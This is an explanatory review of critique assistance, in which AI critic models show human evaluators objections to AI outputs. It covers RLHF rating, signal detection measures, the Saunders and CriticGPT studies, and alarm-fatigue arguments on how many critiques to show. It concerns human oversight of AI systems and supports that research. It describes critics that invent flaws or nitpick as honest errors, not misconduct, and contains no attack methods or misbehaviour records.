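# How showing evaluators several machine critiques at once changes their judgments

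## What critique assistance is and how its effects are measured

In critique assistance, a person reads the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system along with written objections to it from a second AI model, then gives the output a rating or a verdict. The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code or a summary of a document. Each objection is called a critique, and the model that writes the critiques is called the critic. The person is called the evaluator, though studies also use the terms rater, labeler and annotator.

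A machine critic can easily write twenty critiques of an answer instead of one, so the designer of the rating screen has to choose how many to show, in what order, and how many mistaken ones to tolerate. These choices can change the ratings. It is harder to tell whether they make the ratings more accurate, and much of the difficulty comes from how researchers measure the change.

### Why people rate AI outputs

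Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a model. Evaluators score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If evaluators regularly miss a kind of flaw, training can reward it. Companies also use ratings to test models and monitor them in use, and many people outside those companies review AI-written code or documents before relying on them.

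Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described one such workforce, hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's request, summarizes what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of candidate replies. Anthropic, a competitor, confirmed that it also uses human review.

Judging model outputs gets harder as the models improve. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to judge, without AI help, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, treated the human ability to judge outputs as a fundamental limit on RLHF and trained a critic model to improve that ability.

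A critic can help because checking a flaw is usually easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, where confirming that a given line is wrong takes less effort than searching the whole program for it. With a critic searching for flaws, the evaluator only has to check the ones it reports. This fails if the evaluator accepts critiques without checking them, or if checking a particular critique takes as much expertise as finding the flaw would have.

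### An answer with four critiques

Suppose a user asks who took part in the first Moon landing. A model replies that Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface, and that Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. The date is right, but Aldrin was the one who walked on the Moon and Collins the one who stayed in orbit. An evaluator in a hurry recognizes all three names, notices nothing wrong and rates the answer 6 out of 7. The critic then supplies four critiques:

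1. Collins stayed in orbit, and Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong. This critique is valid.
2. The answer does not name the landing site, the Sea of Tranquility. This is a nitpick: true, but too minor to matter for the rating.
3. The landing took place on July 21. This is a false alarm, a critique that names a flaw that is not there. It is a plausible one, because Armstrong's first step, some hours after the landing, fell on July 21 in Universal Time.
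4. The answer names the wrong astronaut as the one who remained with the orbiting spacecraft. This repeats the first critique in other words.

An evaluator who checks each critique accepts only the first and lowers the rating to 3, because the user asked about the crew and the answer gets it wrong. Another evaluator checks none of the critiques and lowers the rating to 2 because there are four of them. Both ratings moved in the right direction, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone which evaluator had checked the critiques.

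The two evaluators would rate a corrected version of the answer differently. If the critique still listed the landing site and the date as errors, the careful evaluator would dismiss both objections and keep the rating high, while the one who counts objections would lower the rating of a correct answer.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A critic's warning about an answer has four possible outcomes.

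| | The critic objects | The critic is silent |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| The answer is sound | False alarm | Correct silence |

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the critic objects to. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critiques catch. Precision, called positive predictive value in research on alarms, is the share of critiques that are valid. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are flawed. When flawed answers are rare, even a critic with a modest false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than valid critiques.

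Precision also depends on what counts as valid. In the Moon example, the critic's recall is perfect because the answer has one flaw that matters and the list includes it. Its precision is three in four if every true statement counts, two in four if nitpicks are excluded, and one in four if the repeat is excluded too. McAleese and colleagues asked about comprehensiveness separately from invented flaws and nitpicks, and found that longer critiques tended to be more comprehensive but also to contain more invented flaws and nitpicks.

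The same four outcomes apply to the evaluator's verdict. Rejecting a flawed answer is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The evaluator can dismiss a bad critique, so the critic's errors don't necessarily become the evaluator's. How often people dismiss bad critiques has to be measured.

### Discrimination and strictness

Critiques can lower an evaluator's ratings in two quite different ways. They can improve discrimination, the ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones. Or they can increase strictness, the readiness to call any answer flawed, whether it is or not. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. Let *H* be the share of flawed answers that the evaluator rejects and *F* the share of sound answers that the evaluator rejects. Then

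*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The quantity *d′* measures discrimination. The quantity *c*, the criterion, measures how much evidence of a flaw the evaluator requires, so a lower *c* means a stricter evaluator.

Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. The last column assumes that half of the answers are flawed.

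| Evaluator | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | *d′* | *c* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| With critiques, only stricter | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| With critiques, only better at discriminating | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 | 81% |

The stricter evaluator catches the most flaws of the three but is no more accurate than someone with no critiques. A researcher who counted only the flaws caught would wrongly rank this evaluator as the best.

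Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, observed a shift of this kind in people. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. Their threshold, *c*, fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with the recommendation. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. Participants who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those with no AI. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination but did not protect against the shift.

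In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case among AI models that audited another assistant's restaurant recommendations. The auditors caught at least 99% of the planted errors whether or not the assistant described how it had checked its work. But as the description grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A test that measured only errors caught would have missed this effect. Because all the auditors were AI models, the experiment is only weak evidence about human evaluators.

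Ratings in critique experiments also make it hard to separate better discrimination from greater strictness. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, evaluators who saw critiques gave model-written summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, against 5.6 from evaluators who saw none, and the two explain that drop equally well. Because the researchers couldn't tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one, they turned to summaries in which the writer had planted a flaw. These summaries show how many real flaws evaluators catch, but measuring strictness also requires answers known to be sound, because only those can produce false alarms.

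Evaluators are sometimes right to be stricter. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds that an item is sound by the stakes in judging a sound item relative to those in judging a flawed one. An evaluator should therefore be strict if flaws are common or if missing one does serious harm. A warning can also justify a temporary change in threshold. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with a warning system does best with a lower threshold after an alert and a higher one when there is no alert.

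That advice assumes that the system sometimes gives no critiques. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write critiques even of perfect answers. Such a critic produces a list whether or not the answer has flaws, so only the content of the critiques, or a score attached to them, can justify a lower rating.

### Errors in using a critic

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and so doing worse than one would unaided. Underreliance means ignoring the machine when it is right. Jain and colleagues measured overreliance on the cases the AI assistant had labeled incorrectly, by checking whether people with the assistant made more errors than an unassisted group. On the cases it had labeled correctly, they counted every error by people with the assistant as underreliance.

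Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as an ability to tell good advice from bad, combined with a general tendency to accept or reject it. In that model, a person should lean toward accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, but doing so is harmful when they are more accurate than the AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can involve compliance, which means acting on a warning, or reliance on silence, which means assuming something is sound because no warning appeared. An evaluator who passes the Moon answer because the critic wrote nothing about it has made the error of relying on silence.

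Anchoring is the tendency of a value or opinion seen early to pull later judgments toward it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people were given the same single AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring would produce this narrower spread, but with only four ratings, it could also be due to chance.

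Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many warnings respond to them less and less. Unlike sensible distrust of a poor critic, it weakens their response to valid warnings as well as false ones.

### Three views, and the evidence that bears on them

Researchers and designers tend to hold one of three views about what to show evaluators. Some would show many critiques, because a flaw that no critique mentions may never be found, while an evaluator can discard a bad critique. Others would show few, because each false alarm, nitpick or repeat takes time and may reduce the attention the evaluator gives to the next valid critique. A third group values human ratings for their independence from the machine, so they would have evaluators form an opinion before seeing critiques, or show them evidence instead of conclusions.

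Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects may not use AI in their reviews, and that employers dismiss those who do. One internal document extends the ban to the writing aid Grammarly. The rule targets tools that contractors bring in themselves and does not address whether a critic built into the rating screen would help them.

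Few experiments vary only the number of critiques, so much of the argument rests on studies of similar kinds of aid. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, listed from most to least closely related to the question. This order does not reflect quality, since a large study of alarms may be better conducted than a small study of critiques.

The most closely related experiments show evaluators written critiques of an answer, and the evaluators can check each objection against the answer. Most of these experiments compare some critiques with none, so they don't show how changing the number of critiques would affect judgments.

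Other experiments give people advice from several AI systems at once. They can vary how many opinions a person sees and how much those opinions agree, which is similar to showing an evaluator a long list of critiques. But unlike a critique, which points to something in the answer that the evaluator can check, an opinion may give only a conclusion.

Experiments on advice from a single AI are more common but less directly relevant. They include Benk and Miller's word task and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people checked AI-generated answers using different kinds of supporting information. Those who had an AI explanation decided quickly but relied on it too much and were less accurate. Such studies provide evidence about overreliance and anchoring, but they cannot measure the effect of adding a fifth or tenth critique.

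Research on alarms and alerts, in settings such as cockpits and hospitals, is the least closely related to critique assistance. It is the most useful on volume and false alarms, because people in these jobs may receive warnings all day and many are false. But an alarm usually gives little or no argument to assess, and the operator often has to respond while busy with something else, whereas an evaluator can stop and read a list of critiques.

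## The case for showing many critiques

The argument for showing many critiques is that a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm. If both the critic and the evaluator overlook a flaw, a bad answer keeps a good rating, whereas the evaluator can check a false alarm and dismiss it. Saunders and colleagues wrote that their critic could help without always being right, though too many invalid critiques would waste the evaluators' time. If wasted time is the only harm, a designer should accept many bad critiques to catch one more real flaw.

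### The reasoning behind it

Saunders and colleagues supported this view with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. A completed sudoku is hard to produce but quick to check, and a person who rates answers unaided can handle tasks of that kind. Other answers are too long or too technical to check directly. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the Saunders study, gave the examples of spotting every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. The analogy suggests that such an answer is good if no critique of it exists that a person would recognize as valid. The person then has to judge only the critiques, rather than the answer as a whole.

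This test works only if the search for critiques is thorough. In the theory, the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists. A real critic writes with some randomness and may need several attempts to find the flaw, so an evaluator who sees only the first attempt will accept flawed answers more often.

How many bad critiques are worth tolerating depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave a formula for this while describing a code-reviewing model at OpenAI. They want a critique to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

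*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0

Here *P* is the probability that the critique is correct, *S* is the cost saved by catching the flaw, *V* is the cost of checking the critique, and *F* is the damage a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it. Solving for *P* gives the lowest probability at which the critique is worth showing:

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose catching a flaw saves an hour of later work and checking a critique takes three minutes. If false alarms do no further damage, a critique is worth showing whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. If each false alarm also does damage equal to half an hour of work, the chance has to exceed about 37%.

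An evaluator who believes a false alarm will rate a sound answer too low, which makes the label wrong just as missing a flaw does. The case for showing many critiques therefore depends on evaluators rejecting most of the bad ones.

### Eight critiques of each summary

Saunders and colleagues ran their experiment with contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each contractor received a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. With no time limit, the contractor had to list as many different flaws in the summary as possible, reading only as much of the passage as necessary, and then rate the summary from 1 to 7.

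In the assisted condition, the contractor also saw up to eight critiques written by a model. The researchers generated each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They removed duplicates and sorted the rest by a helpfulness score, the model's own estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. The contractor could see the scores, and could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

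The model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others in good faith, and the same people wrote a third set with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Contractors with the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than contractors without them, and the increase held for all three kinds of summary. Most of their entries came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The largest increase was in minor flaws, especially information missing from the summary, but contractors also listed more major and critical ones.

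The summaries with deliberate flaws provide the best evidence, because their writers knew what was wrong. The writers checked whether the contractors had found the planted flaw and whether each of the other critiques was valid.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
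| Share of listed critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critic model added many objections, but the share of valid ones in the contractors' final lists hardly changed, which supports the claim that people can filter a list. Because the lists were longer, the number of invalid critiques still rose, from roughly 0.23 per summary without the model to 0.39 with it.

Every summary in this check was flawed, so the check could not measure strictness. Contractors also found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries when they saw critiques, compared with 54% when they did not. Greater strictness could explain part of that rise, and also the lower ratings.

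### From four critiques to eight

In a smaller test earlier in the project, the same researchers showed contractors zero, four or eight critiques.

| Critiques shown | Critiques the contractor listed | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four critiques added an average of 0.32 objections to the contractor's list and the next four added another 0.25, so the benefit had only begun to level off. The second increase is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not certain. The differences in time are small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, showing eight critiques instead of four helped contractors write more objections in almost the same time. But the researchers did not check in this test how many of the objections were valid, or measure whether the ratings became more accurate.

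Most of the eight critiques did not end up on the contractor's list. Some were probably wrong, and others repeated each other. In one randomly chosen example that Saunders and colleagues published, five critiques of an answer remained after duplicates were removed. All five were about the same misspelled word, "principals" for "principles", so they gave the evaluator only one thing to check. Two of them differed only by a full stop.

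Saunders and colleagues' most direct evidence for showing a long list of critiques rather than a short one comes from using critiques to choose between answers. People judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer whose worst valid flaw was less severe. This method picked better answers when people judged eight critiques of each answer than when they judged only the one the model rated most helpful.

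The gap between showing one critique and showing eight may also reflect a poor method of choosing the single critique. The researchers suspected that their helpfulness score favored nitpicks over severe flaws, in which case a person who saw only the top critique would often see a trivial one. A better method might narrow the gap. Even with eight critiques, answers chosen using people's judgments seemed worse than those chosen using the model's direct estimate of whether an answer had any flaw, which involved no written critiques. People also provided the quality ratings used as the standard, and they may have missed some of the same flaws.

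### CriticGPT and code review

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find problems in ChatGPT's answers. For training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors had to aim for bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.

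One published example shows both the benefit and the drawback of a list of critiques. A user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also objected that the function could only read files and that it printed error messages, but the researchers noted that CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were.

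To see how people would use the critic, the researchers gave contractors a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Other contractors then compared the finished reviews and preferred those written with CriticGPT to those without it about 60% of the time. The assisted reviews were much more comprehensive than the unassisted ones, and about as comprehensive as those CriticGPT wrote alone. Invented bugs and nitpicks were most common in reviews by models and least common in reviews by unassisted contractors, who started with a blank form. Assisted contractors started from the machine's list and removed some of its false alarms, and their reviews fell in between.

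McAleese and colleagues found repeatedly that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Contractors working without help caught fewer bugs than the models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, and less because they had gaps in specialist knowledge or because the bugs were difficult.

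The study's researchers ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique visible. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

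The critique is only one possible reason for the difference between 24% and 6%. The higher figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and those were probably worse than the average "flawless" answer. Reviewers who saw a critique may also have judged more strictly. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to show the same flagged answers to a second group without the critiques. Even with a critique, reviewers did not report a problem of that size in about three out of four flagged cases.

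### Choosing the length of a critique

Because longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure with an adjustable preference for length. It uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly contractors would rank a critique. Contractors had instructions to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The search has five steps:

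1. The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a part of the answer, so that it has to comment on something specific. CriticGPT writes four alternative critiques from this starting point.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of the two and makes CriticGPT quote another part of the answer. CriticGPT writes four continuations of each, for a total of eight.
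4. The program again keeps the best two and extends them in the same way, until there have been four rounds. The first round produced four critiques and the other three produced eight each, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, the program selects the critique with the highest total of its reward score and a bonus for each quoted passage it comments on.

A larger bonus tends to favor longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins.

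The researchers tried four bonuses, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four or five comments. They used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. Larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also added false claims. A designer could choose a different balance without retraining the model. People working with CriticGPT did better than the model at any of these settings, writing reviews with fewer false claims for a given level of comprehensiveness.

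McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people who rate answers. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting, training a model on each set and comparing the models, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They acknowledged that this might be wrong, because critics may correct some human biases but introduce others, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make training worse.

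### Effects on the final verdict

The main results of both studies are about the flaws people listed. Both teams also tried to measure whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict, and neither found a clear benefit from model-written critiques.

Saunders and colleagues had begun with a task in which people chose the better of two answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques helped people decide faster. Human-written critiques also produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, while the model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers dropped the task because detecting an effect required too much labeling. The success of the human-written critiques suggests that the method can work but was limited by the quality of the 2022 model's critiques.

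McAleese and colleagues used difficult programming problems with automatic tests that could show whether a solution worked. Contractors saw one working solution and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had searched through many attempted solutions to find such difficult pairs but had used little computation on the critiques. They used an early critic and sampled only one critique per solution, so the result is not evidence against longer lists in particular.

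OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledged that people sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented, though it did not say how often. This contradicts the simplest version of the case for many critiques, which assumes that a bad critique only wastes the time it takes to dismiss.

Arguments against a model's answer can also help in some cases without improving accuracy overall. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. These arguments improved accuracy when the model's answer was wrong, but the researchers found no overall advantage. The arguments may simply have made people more ready to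 reject the model's answer. They may also have helped people judge better, but wrong answers were too rare for the gain to show in the total.

### How hard it is to check a critique

Saunders and colleagues found that two people agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about as often on which of two answers was better. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, people should have agreed about them more often. McAleese and colleagues also found low agreement about which of two critiques was better when contractors reviewed poorly rated code from ChatGPT's training data. Agreement improved considerably when contractors had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques with, but an evaluator at work has no such description.

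Experienced programmers can find checking difficult too. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 post on code review, Trębacz said that very experienced engineers hired to assess a critic's comments struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Several times, she had dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong and discovered only after an hour of investigating that the critic was right. In the example of the formula above, raising the checking time from three minutes to 30 would raise the required probability from 5% to 50%, even if false alarms did no damage beyond the lost time.

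Some evaluators accept critiques they cannot check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist left the same comment on three critiques of one paper, claiming no expertise in the analysis procedure but saying that the critique "seems reasonable". The critiques may well have been valid, but a false critique that sounded as plausible could have been accepted in the same way.

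Looking for more information does not always solve the problem. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Experts sometimes recognize bad machine output. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos by planting errors in some of its output. Experts agreed much less with the planted errors (an average score of 2.73) than with correct output (3.85). Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the output was wrong and 17% where it was right. Their agreement with the output was therefore a poor guide to whether they would change a rating. This is mixed support for showing many critiques, because experts noticed the errors but rarely changed their ratings even when the output was correct.

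It is also easy to overrate a critic when its critiques are hard to check, because an evaluator may reject a flawed answer on the basis of a false critique and still give the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that studies of AI-assisted oversight have paid little attention to whether people find the actual error when they reject an answer. It also described the tasks in earlier critique research, including summarization, as relatively simple. Its own problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law and programming come with expert descriptions of the errors, so researchers can check whether a critique identifies the real one. The planted flaws in the Saunders study served the same purpose on an easier task.

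### Critics since CriticGPT

The critics in the 2022 and 2024 studies are far weaker than current models, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to add similar models to its RLHF labeling process. Its later publications describe a critic with different priorities, which reviews code for programmers.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) described GPT-5-Codex, a model trained partly to review code. Experienced engineers found that its comments on recent changes to open-source software were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the general-purpose GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it had the whole codebase and could run code, and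 specialized training improved the results further.

CriticGPT's designers could make it find more real bugs by accepting more invented ones. Later critics find more real bugs and invent fewer, but instructing any of them to report every possible issue still produces more real findings and more false claims. In a test on problems that people had already confirmed, the newer critic found a large share of the severe ones with little computation, and additional computation mainly reduced false alarms. These studies used different code and different judges from the CriticGPT study, so they do not show how much precision has risen since 2024.

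Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of current precision, because a programmer may ignore a valid comment about something minor or make a change that was not needed. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself and made no comment on the rest, whereas the critic in the Saunders study had to object to every answer. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) can also agree with the solution it reviews.

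Other researchers have kept the division of labor but had people evaluate the critics themselves. For *Counsel* (2026), people assessed the errors that three AI judges had reported in records of AI agents at work. They read only records in which a judge had reported at least one error, because checking a reported error takes less effort than evaluating a whole record from scratch. Nobody checked the remaining records for errors the judges had missed, so the data are more informative about the judges' precision than about their recall, as the paper acknowledges.

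Trębacz and colleagues now prioritize precision over recall when a person will read the critiques, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks during training, they prioritize catching as many potential mistakes as possible and accept oversensitivity, since no programmer has to read the results. A screen for collecting RLHF ratings has features of both settings. Its ratings feed into training, where missed flaws do harm, but a person has to read and check every critique on it.

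## The case for showing few critiques

The argument for showing few critiques comes mainly from alarm researchers. They claim that a warning's usefulness is limited by its precision, the chance that it is right, and that people who receive many false alarms respond more slowly to the true ones or stop responding. If critiques work the same way, bad critiques take time to dismiss and also weaken the effect of the good ones.

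The experiments in this section used alarms and simple decision aids, not written critiques. The calculations about critics use invented numbers to show how the quantities are related.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. Assume also that each flawed answer has one flaw, and that the critic always names that flaw when it objects. If 30 answers in 100 are flawed, the critic raises 24 valid objections and 14 false alarms, so its precision is 24 out of 38, or 63%. If only 10 in 100 are flawed, the same critic raises 8 valid objections and 18 false alarms, and its precision falls to 31%.

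In general, where *b* is the base rate, *R* the critic's recall and *F* its false-alarm rate,

precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

| Flawed answers in 100 | Valid objections | False alarms | Precision | Share of silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 63% | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 99% |

The last column shows what alarm researchers call negative predictive value. It rises as precision falls, because a critic that flags no problem in an answer is more likely to be right when few answers are flawed. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argued that precision and negative predictive value matter most for behavior. People who work with an alarm can learn from experience how often it is right when it sounds and when it is silent, but they cannot easily learn its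 hit rate and false-alarm rate.

As the model under review improves, flawed answers become rarer, and a larger share of the critic's objections are false. An evaluator could therefore lose confidence in a critic that has not changed. For the same reason, a critic tested on a set of answers with many planted flaws will look more precise than it does in ordinary use.

The assumption that the critic always names the real flaw is generous. If it named something else in a quarter of its objections to flawed answers, only 18 of the 38 objections in the first row would be valid, a precision of 47%.

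### Adding more critics

If four such critics examine each answer and make their mistakes independently, an average of 41% of sound answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) will receive no objections, and the other 59% will receive at least one. But together the four critics will catch 99.8% of the flawed answers.

A single objection is as likely to be valid as before, but most of the valid ones now repeat each other. With 30 flawed answers in 100, each additional critic contributes less:

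| | Flaws that no earlier critic named | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|
| First critic | 24 | 14 |
| Second critic | 4.8 | 14 |
| Third critic | 1.0 | 14 |
| Fourth critic | 0.2 | 14 |

The fourth critic adds about 73 false alarms for each new flaw it finds. However, this table leaves out how many critics object to the same answer, which is useful information when the critics are independent. An answer has a 99% chance of being flawed if all four object, but less than a 3% chance if only one does. To use this information, an evaluator has to know how many critics looked at the answer and found nothing, which a merged list of objections does not show.

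Real critics are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, will tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. A simple way to represent this is to assume that all four critics give the same verdict on a random half of the answers and judge independently on the other half. The correlation between any two critics is then 0.5.

| | Independent critics | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical critics |
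|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers with at least one objection | 59% | 40% | 20% |
| Flawed answers with at least one objection | 99.8% | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that an answer is flawed if all four object (30 in 100 flawed) | 99% | 72% | 63% |

When critics are correlated, fewer sound answers attract an objection, but the additional critics also find fewer extra flaws. Agreement between them is less informative too. An evaluator who took four matching objections as near proof of a flaw would be wrong more than a quarter of the time with the partly correlated critics, and with identical critics the three extra objections add no information.

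People may also fail to judge several sources of warnings separately. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while tracking a moving target. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The participants seemed to form a single impression of the whole system instead of judging each aid by its own record. If evaluators treat critics this way, adding a poor critic will lower their trust in a good one. However, the study had only two aids, and neither gave reasons for its warnings.

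### When one more critique is worth showing

The OpenAI formula for showing a critique takes the saving from a valid critique and the damage from a false one as given. Both depend on what the evaluator does, and it helps to write those probabilities out. One more critique is worth showing if

*q* × *m* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *a* × *C* + *t*

where

- *q* is the chance that the critique is valid
- *m* is the chance that a valid critique leads the evaluator to catch a flaw they would otherwise have missed
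- *B* is the benefit of catching that flaw
- *a* is the chance that the evaluator accepts the critique if it is false
- *C* is the harm done by accepting it
- *t* is the cost of reading it.

Solving for *q* gives the break-even point:

*q* > (*aC* + *t*) / (*mB* + *aC*)

Let *B* be 10, *C* be 5, *m* be 0.4, *a* be 0.2 and *t* be 0.5. The critique is then worth showing if its chance of being valid is above 0.30. If evaluators accept half of the false critiques instead of a fifth, that chance must be above 0.46. When 30 answers in 100 are flawed, the critique described above has a precision of 63%, which is above both thresholds. When 10 in 100 are flawed, its precision is 31%, which is just above the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

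*m* can fall as the list grows, because the first critique to name a flaw may well rescue it, but a second critique naming the same flaw rarely will. If *m* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and *a* stays at 0.2, the required chance that a critique is valid rises from 0.30 to 0.75. When *m* is 0.05 or below, even a critique that is certain to be valid is not worth the time it takes to read. This is a reason to show few critiques apart from false alarms, though removing repeats deals with much of the problem.

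The rule treats each critique separately, so it leaves out the harm that most worries researchers who study alarms. Suppose every false critique makes evaluators slightly less responsive, lowering *m* from 0.40 to 0.38 for the next 25 critiques, half of which are valid. The expected loss per false critique is 12.5 × 0.02 × 10, or 2.5 units, compared with an average direct harm of 1 unit when *a* is 0.2. Adding this loss to the direct harm raises the break-even point from 0.30 to 0.53. Only experiments can establish whether such a loss occurs and how large it is.

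### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Manzey and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but became slow when only 25% were. Also in 1995, Bliss and colleagues tested alarm systems in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true, and most people ignored a larger share of the alarms when fewer were true.

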